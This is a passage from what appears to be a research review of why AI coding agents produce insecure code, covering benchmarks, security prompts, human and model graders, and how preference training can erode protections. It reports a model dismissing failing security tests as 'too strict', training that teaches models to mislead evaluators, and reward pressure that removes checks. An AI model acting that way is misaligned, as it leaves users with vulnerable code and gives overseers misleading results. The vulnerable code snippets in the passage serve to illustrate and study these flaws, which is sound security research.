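Three of these models also appear in Kadam's results, with much higher scores. GLM-5.3 had a joint pass rate of 21% here and 44% on SusVibes, Qwen3.8-Max had 22% and 40%, and Kimi K3 had 16% and 42%. When Wu and colleagues added a one-sentence security reminder for GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max, but not Kimi K3, both models rose to about 38%. The tasks differ, but the reminder may account for much of the gap between the two benchmarks. If so, the SusVibes scores overstate how secure the code is when users never mention security.

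### Larger projects and missing protections

Larger tasks did not lead to less secure code. As tasks grew from writing functions to writing larger parts of the project, every model completed fewer of them, but joint pass rates stayed flat or rose. Wu and colleagues suggest that an agent filling a gap in existing code tends to follow the structure that produced the original flaw, while one that builds a whole module can choose a safer design. If so, an existing project can supply insecure patterns as well as safe helper functions.

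Taking more steps didn't help much either. Claude Fable 5 took the fewest steps and had the best joint pass rate. Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 took about twice as many steps and did worse. For most models, secure solutions took about as many steps as insecure ones.

An agent can test its own code and still miss a security flaw. In one run, Kimi K3 had to rebuild a Java service that imports uploaded archives containing data in YAML, a text format. The agent wrote 33 checks and used them to find and fix a bug with corrupt archives. Its code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests. The agent had used a YAML loader that creates any kind of Java object specified in the file, which can let an attacker run code on the server. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used a safe loader for the same task.

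The agents' success also depended heavily on the type of flaw. Across the six models, the joint pass rate was 34% for memory safety, 24% each for path handling and injection, 18% for access control and 15% for input validation. The agents succeeded in only three of 126 attempts at tasks involving server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes the server fetch an address it shouldn't, and in one of 144 attempts at tasks where the code could reveal private information.

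Wu and colleagues conclude that agents add protections that are part of writing code well, such as checking that data fits in memory, but miss those that depend on an unstated policy, such as who may see a record. Ambiguity may explain some of these failures, since the team had switched off the interactive tools that would have let the agents ask the user about the policy. The two worst results rest on only 15 of the 150 vulnerabilities.

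When users ask for a complete application, the agent makes even more of these decisions. It chooses how people log in, how long sessions last and which outside packages to install, often without anyone reading the relevant code, as *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) points out. BaxBench tests this on a smaller scale with 392 tasks. In each one, the model writes the entire server side of an application from a description, and the benchmark's software then attacks it. Kadam gave the 13 models one attempt at each task, without an agent's loop. Depending on the model, between 26% and 59% of the programs both worked and resisted the attacks. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 59%. This is close to the 57% it scored as an agent on SusVibes, but the two benchmarks' tasks are too different to show what the loop contributes.

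Security experts on the *Last Secure Code Benchmark* team examined 20 failed attempts by each model and found some clues to the causes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol often reproduced the public project's original code from memory, including its vulnerability, which suggests the cause was pretraining rather than helpfulness training. Kimi K3 instead treated the specification as a complete list of what to do. When its own tests revealed a security problem, it sometimes concluded that "the test is too strict" and left the code unchanged. This is closer to what one would expect from a model that has learned to satisfy only the stated request, but the experts saw only the finished models and could not tell which training stage produced the behaviour.

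## Can the models write the secure version when asked?

Comparing a model's code with and without a security reminder helps explain why its default code is insecure. If one extra sentence in the prompt gets the model to add the ownership check to the invoice endpoint, the model could already write the check but left it out by default. It could have learned to leave the check out from public code as easily as from helpfulness training, so a successful reminder doesn't show that helpfulness training is the cause.

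A failed reminder is harder to interpret, because the model may be unable to write the protection or may not notice that the code needs it. Researchers can partly separate these explanations by comparing a general reminder with one that names the flaw. If only the second works, the model can write the protection but doesn't notice the flaw without being told.

Studies of coding agents found mixed results. A one-sentence reminder nearly doubled two models' joint pass rates on Wu and colleagues' benchmark, but on SusVibes, naming the weakness helped Claude 4 Sonnet no more than a general reminder did.

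### Reminders for whole applications

BaxBench, the benchmark of server applications on which Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59%, includes reminders in its design. Its tasks combine 28 applications with 14 web frameworks (libraries for building servers) in six programming languages. Each prompt describes the addresses the application should offer and what each should do. The benchmark's software first sends the finished application ordinary requests to check whether it works, then attacks it.

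For example, an application that works out sums typed by its users might contain this line:

```python
result = eval(expression)
```

Python's `eval` function returns 4 for `2 + 2`, so the application passes an ordinary test. But `eval` also runs almost any other Python expression, including one that reads a file on the server. An exploit can send such an expression and check whether the application returns the file's contents.

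Researchers can give each task with no mention of security, with a general security reminder, or with a reminder that names the flaws the exploits target. The benchmark's developers call the last an unrealistic upper bound because a real user wouldn't have a list of those flaws. According to Kadam, exploits succeeded against around half of each model's working programs in the original tests.

In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026), a model received security requirements from a general knowledge base, and its code was about as secure as with the reminder that named the flaws. This suggests that a model can use security advice not written for the particular attacks.

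A reminder can look more useful than it is when security is measured only among working applications. In a run without a reminder, the model wrote 26 working applications out of 28, and 17 of those resisted every attack. In another run, a coding agent given the security requirements wrote only 19 working applications, of which 16 resisted every attack. The secure share of working applications was higher in the second run (84% compared with 65%), but the joint pass rate was slightly lower (57% compared with 61%).

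The requirements may not have caused the loss of function, because the two runs used different frameworks and only the second used an agent. Some security tests failed to finish on five applications in the first run and ten in the second, so both counts of secure applications may be too high.

A second method has a language model work out the likely risks of a task before it writes the code. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) compares this method, called BRACE, with general security instructions on BaxBench. BRACE gave the best balance of function and security in all three programming languages tested, with the largest gain in Go, but it modestly reduced functionality.

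The same paper also tests more directly whether the content of the advice matters. On a separate set of tasks, Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, received either BRACE's advice or advice about a randomly chosen weakness. With BRACE's advice, 94% of its C++ answers were safe, compared with 14% with the random advice. In Java the figures were 96% and 67%. So even a small model could usually write the safe version when the advice addressed the right weakness. The gap probably exaggerates the benefit of BRACE's advice over a plain request, because advice about an irrelevant weakness may distract the model from the real one.

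### More explicit advice

If models write insecure code only because the prompt doesn't say what to protect against, more explicit advice should keep making their code safer. *The Security Gap in AI-Generated Code* (Flood, 2026), a study from the security firm IOActive, tested this with nine models and six levels of advice. The basic requests read like ordinary messages from a developer and contain no security terms. Automated detectors gave each answer two points if it was secure, one if its protection was incomplete and none if it was vulnerable. The table shows the percentage of available points for four models and the average for all nine.

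| What the request added | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o Mini | CodeLlama 34B | Average of all nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55.9% | 55.3% | 54.1% | 60.3% | 57.0% |
| "Write secure code" | 61.7% | 59.1% | 51.1% | 53.9% | 55.2% |
| The type of threat | 59.9% | 58.2% | 54.2% | 54.5% | 56.0% |
| Detailed security principles | 60.5% | 60.7% | 54.5% | 55.2% | 56.8% |
| Examples of secure and insecure code | 61.8% | 59.8% | 59.0% | 56.0% | 58.5% |
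| An instruction to review and fix the answer | 61.4% | 61.9% | 54.2% | 53.6% | 57.0% |

Flood expected each level to improve on the one before, but the results contradicted this. Telling the models to "write secure code" raised the two Claude models' scores by four to six points and lowered the other seven models' scores. Even examples of the secure pattern, which nearly give the model the answer, raised the average by only 1.5 points.

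The scores may not be a good measure of security, so these results don't establish that most of the models lack the ability to write secure code. The detectors don't check whether the code works, so a model can score well by leaving out a risky feature. StarCoder2, a small open-weight model from 2024, scored higher than GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 on the study's basic requests. The detectors also flagged every JavaScript answer in the SQL injection category, although Veracode found that models usually avoid SQL injection flaws.

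Random variation could account for some of the smaller differences. Flood had 20 models answer the same requests five times, at a setting that makes their answers more varied. The gap between a model's best and worst scores averaged 6.65 points. That test used fewer requests than the comparison of advice, so the scores in the table may vary less.

Testing a model without its coding application can also understate what the model can do. GPT-5.4 scored 59.5% when Flood sent it the basic requests directly. It scored 78.7% inside Codex, OpenAI's coding application, which adds its own instructions and tools, even though the user still didn't ask for security. The score rose to 83.8% when Flood added a "security skill", a set of standing instructions about security. Claude Opus 4.6 gained less from its own application, Claude Code, going from 55.9% to 63.4%.

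Four older models tested by He and colleagues also responded weakly to reminders. The researchers gave them short tasks, sampled 100 programs for each task, and used CodeQL to look for one flaw. The general reminder was to write code without any vulnerabilities, and the specific reminder included the flaw's number and a short description of it.

| Share of programs with the tested flaw | No reminder | General reminder | Reminder naming the flaw |
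|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36.7% | 32.2% | 29.0% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 36.9% | 35.1% | 29.4% |
| OctoCoder | 39.5% | 35.9% | 36.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 45.3% | 43.2% | 42.6% |

Naming the flaw in the prompt removed about a fifth of GPT-3.5's insecure programs, but only about 6% of Mistral's. He et al. conclude that prompting isn't enough and that developers should train models for security instead.

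That conclusion is reasonable for these models, but they may have been able to write the secure version and simply been poor at following a long instruction that combined a programming task with a warning. When He and colleagues trained six small models on pairs of secure and insecure programs, about 90% of the code the models then wrote was free of the tested flaw. Small size alone therefore didn't prevent the models from writing secure code, though the training may have supplied knowledge they had lacked.

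Kadam gives a more general reason for caution about prompting. When prompts requested high-quality code from four recent models, a static analyser found more maintainability problems in their answers. Complexity measures and LLM judges' scores hardly changed. The result shows that asking for a desirable property can fail to produce it, but it isn't evidence that reminders make code less secure, because maintainability concerns how easily people can read and change code.

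Kadam used the same benchmarks to compare published techniques for making code more secure. The techniques reduced detector warnings far more often than they raised the joint pass rate. Flood's scores and those of He and colleagues don't depend on whether the code works, so the gains they found may be larger than those a user would see.

### Knowing the rule and following it

Kadam's review describes a study by Patir and colleagues that covers prompting, training and agent-based methods for secure code. They measured a gap between what models know about secure coding and what they apply in their programs. When a model knows a security rule but doesn't apply it, teaching it more security principles may help less than something that prompts it to use them.

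In tests of two older systems, the models fixed some security flaws once somebody pointed them out, but not others. In an early test from 2023, Khoury and colleagues had ChatGPT write 21 programs. Sixteen fell below minimal security standards, and ChatGPT could correct only seven after further prompting, as He and colleagues recount. Fu and colleagues gave GitHub's Copilot Chat more help by showing it warnings from static analysers. It then fixed up to 55.5% of its security flaws, according to Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) in *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?*.

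Repeated answers to the same request provide another clue. In Flood's repeated runs, 13.8% of the tests received full marks in one run and no marks in another. One task was to read XML, a text format in which a file can instruct a careless program to load other files from the server. The model sometimes turned this feature off and sometimes left it on:

```python
etree.XMLParser()                                          # vulnerable
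etree.XMLParser(resolve_entities=False, no_network=True)   # secure
```

When a model writes the second line only some of the time, an unreliable habit explains its failures better than a lack of ability does.

If a model writes the secure version some of the time, asking several times and keeping the best answer may help. Kadam compared this approach, using a static analyser to help rank the answers, with methods such as planning and having the model revise its own code. With the same number of model calls, choosing among repeated answers did as well or better in most comparisons, including on CWEval and BaxBench. Some of the apparent benefit of asking a model to review its code may therefore come from giving it another try.

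People also leave out protections that they know how to write. In *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies* (2018), Alena Naiakshina and colleagues at the University of Bonn asked 40 computer science students to program the registration process for a social network. They told only half of the students to store the passwords securely. A careful programmer does this by storing a hash of each password, a scrambled value that the website can use to check a login but that an attacker can't easily turn back into the password. Of the 20 students who were told to, 14 attempted a secure solution, compared with two of the 20 who weren't.

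Some students said they would have stored the passwords securely if they had been working for a company. To test this, Naiakshina and colleagues (2019) hired freelance developers online for a similar job. The freelancers generally didn't store passwords securely either unless the client asked. Some who tried to used outdated methods or misunderstood what secure storage requires, so the client's request did not make up for missing knowledge.

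These experiments weaken the argument that a model's insecure defaults must come from helpfulness training. Most of the students and freelancers omitted a protection that nobody requested, without any preference training or test-based reinforcement learning. People like them also write much of the public code used in pretraining, so a model could learn the omission there. But a client or teacher who checks only whether the feature works may encourage people to leave out protections, just as a reward for passing tests encourages a model to do so.

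### Which flaws are habits?

Wang and colleagues varied how clearly the request describes the task and never mentioned security. This helps separate insecure code written out of habit from insecure code caused by misunderstanding the request. They designed 165 tasks, each a single Python function, and wrote four versions of every request. The versions are about equally long and range from a detailed one that reads like an expert engineer's to a vague one that reads like a beginner's, with missing details and occasional contradictions.

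Ten models wrote code for these requests, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2. An automated reviewer compared the code with a checklist for the relevant weakness, and the team counted only code that fulfilled the request. Across eight broad groups of weaknesses, the average flaw rate rose from 19% for the most detailed requests to 34% for the vaguest. Rewording the requests without changing their meaning made little difference.

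The team also had the models act as security experts, look for vulnerabilities in their own code and fix them. The table shows flaw rates for four of the groups before and after this review.

| Type of flaw | Detailed request | Vague request | Detailed request, after review | Vague request, after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | 14% | 50% | 15% | 42% |
| Handling of errors and unusual conditions | 23% | 59% | 29% | 49% |
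| Protection mechanisms, such as encryption | 32% | 38% | 19% | 28% |
| Injection and similar flaws | 31% | 31% | 15% | 20% |

A clearer task description didn't reduce injection flaws, but the security review removed about half of them when the request was detailed. Wang and colleagues explain that the easiest way to build a database query or a web page is to join pieces of text together, which is unsafe however well the user describes the feature. The model can often write a safer version, and does so when prompted to consider attackers. Flaws in encryption and other protection mechanisms follow a similar pattern, perhaps because avoiding them often depends on recalling the right library or setting.

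Access control is different because asking for a security review lowered the flaw rate for vague requests only from 50% to 42%, while detailed requests lowered it to 14% without a review. The main problem therefore seems to be ambiguity. For the invoice endpoint, "Return the invoice if it belongs to the logged-in customer" would specify which check to write without mentioning security.

This example also shows a weakness in the study. Wang and colleagues excluded security instructions from every version, but a precise description of a feature can still contain an access rule. If the detailed request states a requirement that the vague one leaves implicit, the lower flaw rate shows that the models follow stated rules, not that they have better defaults. The results also depend on an automated reviewer, since the team did not test the programs by attacking them.

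Failures to handle errors and unusual conditions look more like a limit of ability. Even with a detailed request, 23% of the working programs had a flaw of this kind, and the security review raised the figure to 29%. Handling these cases well means anticipating many ways the program could fail, and no single safe function covers them all. Ability may also be the limit on the larger SusVibes tasks, where Claude 4 Sonnet often could not write a secure feature even with the type of weakness identified. In a large project, the model has to find every place where an attacker's input can do harm and add protection without breaking the feature.

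The same flaw can also have different causes in different models. Naming the flaw did little for the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model in 2024, while advice about the right risk worked very well for Qwen3-8B, a newer model of about the same size. The tasks and the advice differed, so the comparison is rough, but a newer model may be able to avoid a flaw that an older one couldn't, even if it still produces that flaw by default.

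For some protections, the available tests can't show whether models omit them out of habit or because they reasonably assume the protection exists elsewhere. In Flood's study, 80 of 81 answers to prompts where rate limiting was relevant did not include it. Rate limiting restricts how often a client can make a request, which stops an attacker from trying thousands of passwords. It often takes only a few lines of code, so the models could probably have written it. But many companies apply the limit in separate software in front of the application, and a model given only the prompt can't determine whether that software exists.

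## How could training on approval leave security out, or push it out?

Training on a reward can change what a model writes only if some answers earn more reward than others. Suppose that before preference training a model writes the protected invoice endpoint 60% of the time and the short one 40% of the time. If raters see no difference between them, both earn the same reward on average, and the model should go on writing each about as often as before. This is *neglect*. If the protection has a drawback that raters can see, the protected version earns less reward and becomes rarer. This is a *trade*, because the model gives up security in exchange for something raters like.

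Both neglect and a trade could leave a finished model writing insecure code, but helpfulness training is the cause only under a trade. The share of secure code should stay level during training under neglect and fall under a trade, with the largest drop in the protections that have the most visible drawbacks. A 2048-bit RSA key takes no more code than a 1024-bit one, so a trade should hardly affect key length. It is more likely to remove the ownership check, which adds several lines and a database lookup.

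### What a protection costs the user

The most obvious drawback of secure code is its length. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure Code Generation*, wrote a secure and an insecure solution for each of 255 Python tasks. The secure ones average 13.9 lines and the insecure ones 7.8. Protection accounts for somewhat less than the full gap, because some secure solutions also contain general checks, such as whether a folder name is text. Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, also assume that most security fixes add code, and their reward lets a program grow by up to 50% in lines without a penalty.

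A protection can also make a demonstration fail. One of the 255 tasks is to load data in pickle, Python's own format for saving objects. A pickle file can contain instructions that run as soon as a program loads it, so the secure solution accepts only JSON, a plain text format. In simplified form:

```python
return pickle.loads(data)                # loads pickle, can run an attacker's code
return json.loads(data.decode("utf-8"))  # safe, but rejects pickle
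```

A user who tries the secure version on an ordinary pickle file gets an error, and has a fair complaint if the file came from their own program. *ParanoiaEval* (2026), a benchmark of unnecessary defensive work by coding agents, pairs tasks so that the same precaution is appropriate in one and superfluous in the other. A rater who marks down a protection may therefore be judging the risk correctly.

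The protected invoice endpoint also takes more setup, because it needs a database table that links each file to a customer. Someone who pastes it into a new project containing only a folder of PDFs will see "not found", while the short version works immediately.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented, to show how the mechanism works. A rater compares the two invoice endpoints and notices the missing ownership check with probability $q$. A rater who notices always picks the secure version. A rater who doesn't notice picks it only 40% of the time, because the other version is shorter and easier to try out. The secure version then wins with probability

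$$P(\text{secure wins}) = q + 0.4(1 - q) = 0.4 + 0.6q$$

This exceeds one half only if $q$ is more than one in six. If raters notice the flaw one time in ten, the secure version wins 46% of comparisons. The Bradley-Terry formula turns this into a difference in reward:

$$r_{\text{secure}} - r_{\text{insecure}} = \ln\frac{0.46}{0.54} \approx -0.16$$

How much such a small difference matters depends on how hard the developers push the model towards high rewards. Preference training usually maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the model as it was before this stage. A number called $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard solution to this problem:

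$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(\frac{r(x, y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and $\pi_{\text{new}}$ are the probabilities of answer $y$ to request $x$ before and after training, and $Z(x)$ makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Dividing the formula for a secure answer by the formula for an insecure one cancels $Z(x)$, so the new odds of the secure answer are the old odds multiplied by $\exp((r_{\text{secure}} - r_{\text{insecure}})/\beta)$.

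With a secure rate of 60%, the old odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the multiplier is $e^{-1.6}$, or about 0.2. The new odds are 0.3, a secure rate of about 23%. With no difference in reward, the multiplier is 1 and the rate stays at 60%.

| Chance that the rater notices | Secure version wins | Reward difference | Secure rate afterwards, β = 1 | Secure rate afterwards, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
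| 0 | 40% | −0.41 | 50% | 3% |
| 1 in 10 | 46% | −0.16 | 56% | 23% |
| 1 in 6 | 50% | 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 in 10 | 58% | +0.32 | 67% | 97% |

A small $\beta$ turns a slight preference among raters into a strong habit in the model, in either direction. If the protection had no visible drawback, raters who missed the flaw would choose at random, and the secure version would win 55% of the time when one rater in ten noticed. At a $\beta$ of 0.1, the secure rate would then rise from 60% to 92%. That level of attention would be more than enough to preserve such a protection, though it can't save one with a drawback that raters see. With a small $\beta$, neglect in the strict sense therefore requires that almost nobody notices the flaw and almost nobody minds the protection.

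A $\beta$ of 0.1 isn't extreme. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used 0.04 for its standard training and 0.12 for a stricter variant. But the formula describes the result of perfect optimisation, and real training usually stops well short of that.

The example also assumes that the reward model learns the raters' preference about this one check. Distinguishing a 46% win rate from 50% takes roughly 600 comparisons, and real preference data seldom contain hundreds of pairs that differ only in an ownership check. A reward model is more likely to learn a broader preference, such as one for short code or for code that runs on the first attempt. Any pressure on the ownership check would then be a side effect of that preference.

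### When tests supply the reward

A test suite of ordinary requests gives both invoice endpoints full marks, so the difference in reward is zero and the odds stay the same for any value of $\beta$. This is pure neglect, since tests can't reward behavior they don't exercise.

*Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks* (2026) reports that coding agents often take more precautions than a task needs, such as rerunning a test on code that hasn't changed. At almost every point where this excess began, the project's files stayed the same whichever action the agent chose, and the overcautious runs succeeded as often as the rest. A reward for success therefore did not discourage the extra precautions. By the same reasoning, it does not encourage a model to add a check that no test exercises.

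In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.4 on SusVibes, a benchmark of Python features that once had a security flaw. In one scaffold, the model's code met the functional standard on 93% of the tasks but the security standard on only 28%. A reward based only on the functional tests would therefore have approved insecure code on at least 64% of the tasks.

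Tests can also make a model trade security for a higher score. *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures function by the share of tests a program passes. Suppose the invoice task has ten tests, and one of them puts a PDF in the invoice folder but doesn't add the matching database entry. The short endpoint sends the file and passes, while the protected one finds no entry, returns "not found" and scores 0.9. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, that difference would lower the secure rate from 60% to 36%. Under the all-or-nothing reward that Chang and colleagues use, the protected endpoint would score 0, and the formula would make it rarer than one answer in 10,000. The careless test would remove only the ownership lookup. The path check would remain, because the file is in the right folder.

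How a reward scores errors also matters. *SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) gives partial credit to programs that don't pass any tests: 0.2 for valid syntax, 0.4 for running without an error and 0.6 for printing anything. A program that stops with an error when it receives a suspicious input could therefore score lower than one that prints a wrong answer, but only if the tests include such an input.

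Sijwali and Saha also based 40% of the reward on a static analyser's warnings. In their evaluation on 20 programming puzzles per model, the analyser gave no warnings, so every program received the same security score. Adding security to the reward has no effect if the tasks offer no opportunity to write insecure code.

People who judge code by trying it out create much the same incentive as a thin test suite. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found in a pilot study that evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. To imitate them, the team rewarded a small coding model for passing the two simplest tests of each task. Afterwards, evaluators approved its programs 14 percentage points more often, but the programs were hardly more likely to be correct.

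Chandna, Fluri and Carroll questioned that result in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a reanalysis of the study for ICLR Blogposts. They found that the training software had cut off the problem description in about a third of the programming tasks and limited each program to 384 tokens. The token limit may have encouraged dense code that is hard to check. When they repaired similar faults in one of the study's question-answering experiments, training made the model more accurate and the misleading effect disappeared. They did not rerun the programming experiment. The programming tasks were also algorithm puzzles, so even if the original result holds, it concerns ordinary bugs, not security.

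### When security comes along with something else

The formula applies to whole answers, so the secure rate can change even if no rater or test ever examines security. It rises if secure answers tend to be better in some way that the reward does measure. Database queries are a good example:

```python
db.execute("SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = '" + name + "'")
db.execute("SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = ?", (name,))
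```

The first query is open to SQL injection. It also breaks for a customer called O'Brien, because the database reads the apostrophe as the end of the name. The second query has neither problem. A test suite that includes O'Brien therefore rewards the secure version, even if its author was thinking only about names.

This might help explain why current models usually avoid SQL injection. It can't be the whole explanation, because the models in Veracode's tests rarely protect against cross-site scripting, even though that protection has a similar benefit. It involves neutralising text before displaying it on a web page, and without that step a comment containing `<` may not display properly.

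Instruction tuning could raise security in a similar way. Developers who select clear, well-organised programs as example answers may end up with the work of careful programmers, who also tend to validate their inputs. The model would then learn the protections along with the style. Kadam reports one result that fits this idea. The more capable models wrote code that was more secure and easier to maintain, though not more efficient. But comparing finished models can't show that learning to write cleaner code made any of them more secure.

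### Do reward models prefer longer answers?

In the worked example, raters who miss the flaw lean towards the shorter program. Early reward models instead favoured longer answers. Singhal and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on three collections of preferences, then compared answers of similar length from before and after training to separate the reward gained by writing better answers from the reward gained by writing longer ones. After they accounted for length, only 2% of the gain remained for general questions, but 53% remained for technical questions from StackExchange, the collection closest to programming.

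They then replaced the reward model with a formula that scored answers only by length. For the general questions, LLM judges preferred the resulting answers to the untrained model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% after normal training. For the technical questions, the figures were 59% and 58%. The judges may also have been biased towards length, so the comparison doesn't prove that the longer answers were better.

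If such a bias carried over to code, it would favour the secure version. Suppose raters who miss the flaw pick the longer endpoint, which has the ownership check, 60% of the time instead of 40%. Even if nobody noticed the flaw, training would raise the secure rate from 60% to 99%, according to the formula with a $\beta$ of 0.1. The effect would probably be much weaker in practice, because a model can lengthen an answer more easily with comments and explanations than with an ownership check.

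Newer reward models don't all prefer longer answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each model chose between a wrong answer and a correct one, and the correct answer was either concise or padded to almost three times the length. An older model favoured the padded answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, overcorrected and sometimes chose a concise wrong answer over a long correct one. A reward model that prefers short answers might also give code a lower score for the extra lines that protect an endpoint, although results on mathematics problems are a poor guide to how it would score code.

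Penalising length directly has side effects too. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) subtracted points for every token while training a small language model. Its answers became shorter, but also expressed more confidence and were less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Without the penalty, the same training changed neither confidence nor accuracy.

A length penalty could reward a coding model for removing security checks. With ordinary tests alone, the invoice endpoint earns the same reward with or without the ownership check. If each line lowers the reward, the model can score higher by deleting code the tests don't exercise, such as that check. It is unknown whether this happens in practice, or whether length bias overall adds or removes protective code. Kadam notes that research on how training makes answers longer has not examined code quality directly.

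## Do the people and models that grade code reward security nobody asked for?

In the worked example, training makes the ownership check rarer unless raters notice its absence at least one time in six. That threshold depends on invented numbers, so we still need to know how often real graders notice a missing protection and whether they then choose the version that has it. The evidence is indirect, and most of it comes from experiments in which people or models choose between two programs and from studies of people who work with a coding assistant.

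### What human graders notice

In *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) had 18 software developers compare pairs of programs. Their benchmark, CodePrefBench, contains 1,364 pairs. In 660 of them one program is correct and the other has a bug, in 352 one is faster, and in 207 one is more secure. The other 145 record which of the two the developers would rather use.

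The security pairs come from CyberSecEval, the collection of vulnerable code that also supplied some of Kabanov's tasks. GPT-4o repaired Python programs in which a static analyser had found a flaw, and the team reran the analyser to confirm each repair. GPT-4o also wrote a request that fitted the flawed and repaired versions equally well. Three developers judged each pair by majority vote. They knew they were judging security, whereas ordinary users aren't told to look for security flaws.

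The developers' accuracy was 84.9% for correctness but only 59.7% for security. These scores count a pair without a clear preference as half right, so 59.7% overstates how often the developers were right about security. Removing the half credit gives the following split.

| Property | Chose the better program | No preference | Chose the worse program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 75.5% | 18.8% | 5.7% |
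| Speed | 69.6% | 10.6% | 19.8% |
| Security | 22.7% | 73.9% | 3.4% |

The developers picked the secure program in about 47 of the 207 pairs, picked the vulnerable one in about seven, and called the other 153 equally secure. If lucky guesses were as common as unlucky ones, the majority really identified the flaw in about 40 pairs, or 19%.

That is barely above the one in six of the worked example, even though the conditions favoured finding flaws. The developers were looking for security flaws, and they spent about nine minutes on each security or speed comparison, versus just under seven for correctness. Nearly all had more than two years of programming experience, and every confidence rating they gave for security was "high" or "very high". A rater with several answers to grade and no instruction to think about attackers would probably notice fewer flaws.

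But some of the 153 ties may have been reasonable. The vulnerability labels came from a static analyser, and some of its warnings may have been false alarms. The majority vote also hides cases where one of the three developers saw the problem.

When the developers expressed a preference, they chose the secure program 87% of the time. This fits neglect better than a trade, because these graders mostly failed to see the protection and showed little sign of disliking it. The experiment can't rule out that ordinary users dislike it, though, because developers who are judging security have no reason to mark a program down for being longer or harder to set up.

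### People who use an assistant

People who use a coding assistant also grade its code when they accept it or ask for changes. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave five programming tasks to 47 people, most of them students. They randomly assigned 33 to work with an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model and 14 to work without one. Both groups could search the web. One task was to open the file at a given path but refuse any file outside a certain folder. This is the same path check as in the invoice endpoint, except that here it was explicitly requested.

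The people with the assistant wrote insecure solutions more often on four of the five tasks. They were also more likely to believe their code was secure. If a company had asked these users to rate the assistant's answers, they would presumably have given some of the insecure ones good ratings.

The participants already knew that the tasks were related to security, so the flaws didn't come from forgetting the subject. A sixth task came closer to an unstated requirement, because it asked for a function that displays a user's text in the browser window without saying that the text might be hostile. Perry and colleagues left it out of their analysis because it was too vague, and many people just opened a pop-up message. But none of those who used the assistant to insert the text into the page neutralised the text first, which left the page open to cross-site scripting.

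Later and parallel studies agree more about users' misplaced confidence than about whether assistants make code less secure. In an experiment by Sandoval and colleagues, described in *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024), people writing C code with an assistant introduced only about 10% more security bugs than people without one. Perry's team also found mixed results on their one C task. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) studied 44 professional developers working both with and without GitHub Copilot. Copilot helped them write working code, especially on the harder tasks, but none wrote a fully secure solution with or without it, although they knew the researchers would evaluate security. Only a few thought about security explicitly when using Copilot, and many didn't realise that their finished code was insecure.

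These studies measured the code people ended up with, so they don't isolate how people judge an assistant's answer, but they do show that users often accept insecure code as finished. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a smaller study that interviewed and observed 15 professional engineers, reported that assistants wrote plausible code but left out protections unless an engineer asked for them. If the user doesn't notice that protections are missing, their approval isn't evidence of whether the code has them.

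### Models that know what to look for

Language models did far better than the developers on CodePrefBench's security pairs and worse on correctness.

| Grader | Accuracy on correctness | Accuracy on security |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of three developers | 85% | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 69% | 99% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 66% | 98% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 59% | 71% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52% | 53% |

A grader often has to trace a program step by step to find an ordinary bug, while many security flaws are visible in a single line, such as a call to an unsafe function. A model trained on a lot of text about security can recognise such a line. The test may also be easy because GPT-4o wrote every repair, so a model might recognise a repaired program by its style without understanding the flaw. The last two models scored low largely because of ties. Gemma 2 9B showed no clear preference in about 95% of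 the security pairs.

These models also received an instruction to judge security. Liu and colleagues left that instruction out when they tested two small judges, which they had trained on pairs of weaker and improved programs.

| Instruction to the judge | Security accuracy, Mistral Nemo (12B) | Security accuracy, Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge security | 95.2% | 91.8% |
| A general statement about code quality | 92.3% | 91.8% |
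| No criterion | 82.6% | 73.9% |

This is one of the closest tests of whether a grader rewards security that nobody asked for, and the answer is a qualified yes. Without any criterion, both judges chose the secure program about three-quarters of the time or more. Telling them to look for good code recovered most or all of the loss from having no criterion. Their training helps explain this, because they had learned from code changes and critiques that a repaired program is usually better than the original. The programs in each pair also had unusually few differences besides the security check. In ordinary preference data, answers can also differ in approach, length, explanation and correctness, and a judge without a criterion has to weigh the missing check against all of those.

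### Do reward models prefer the secure version?

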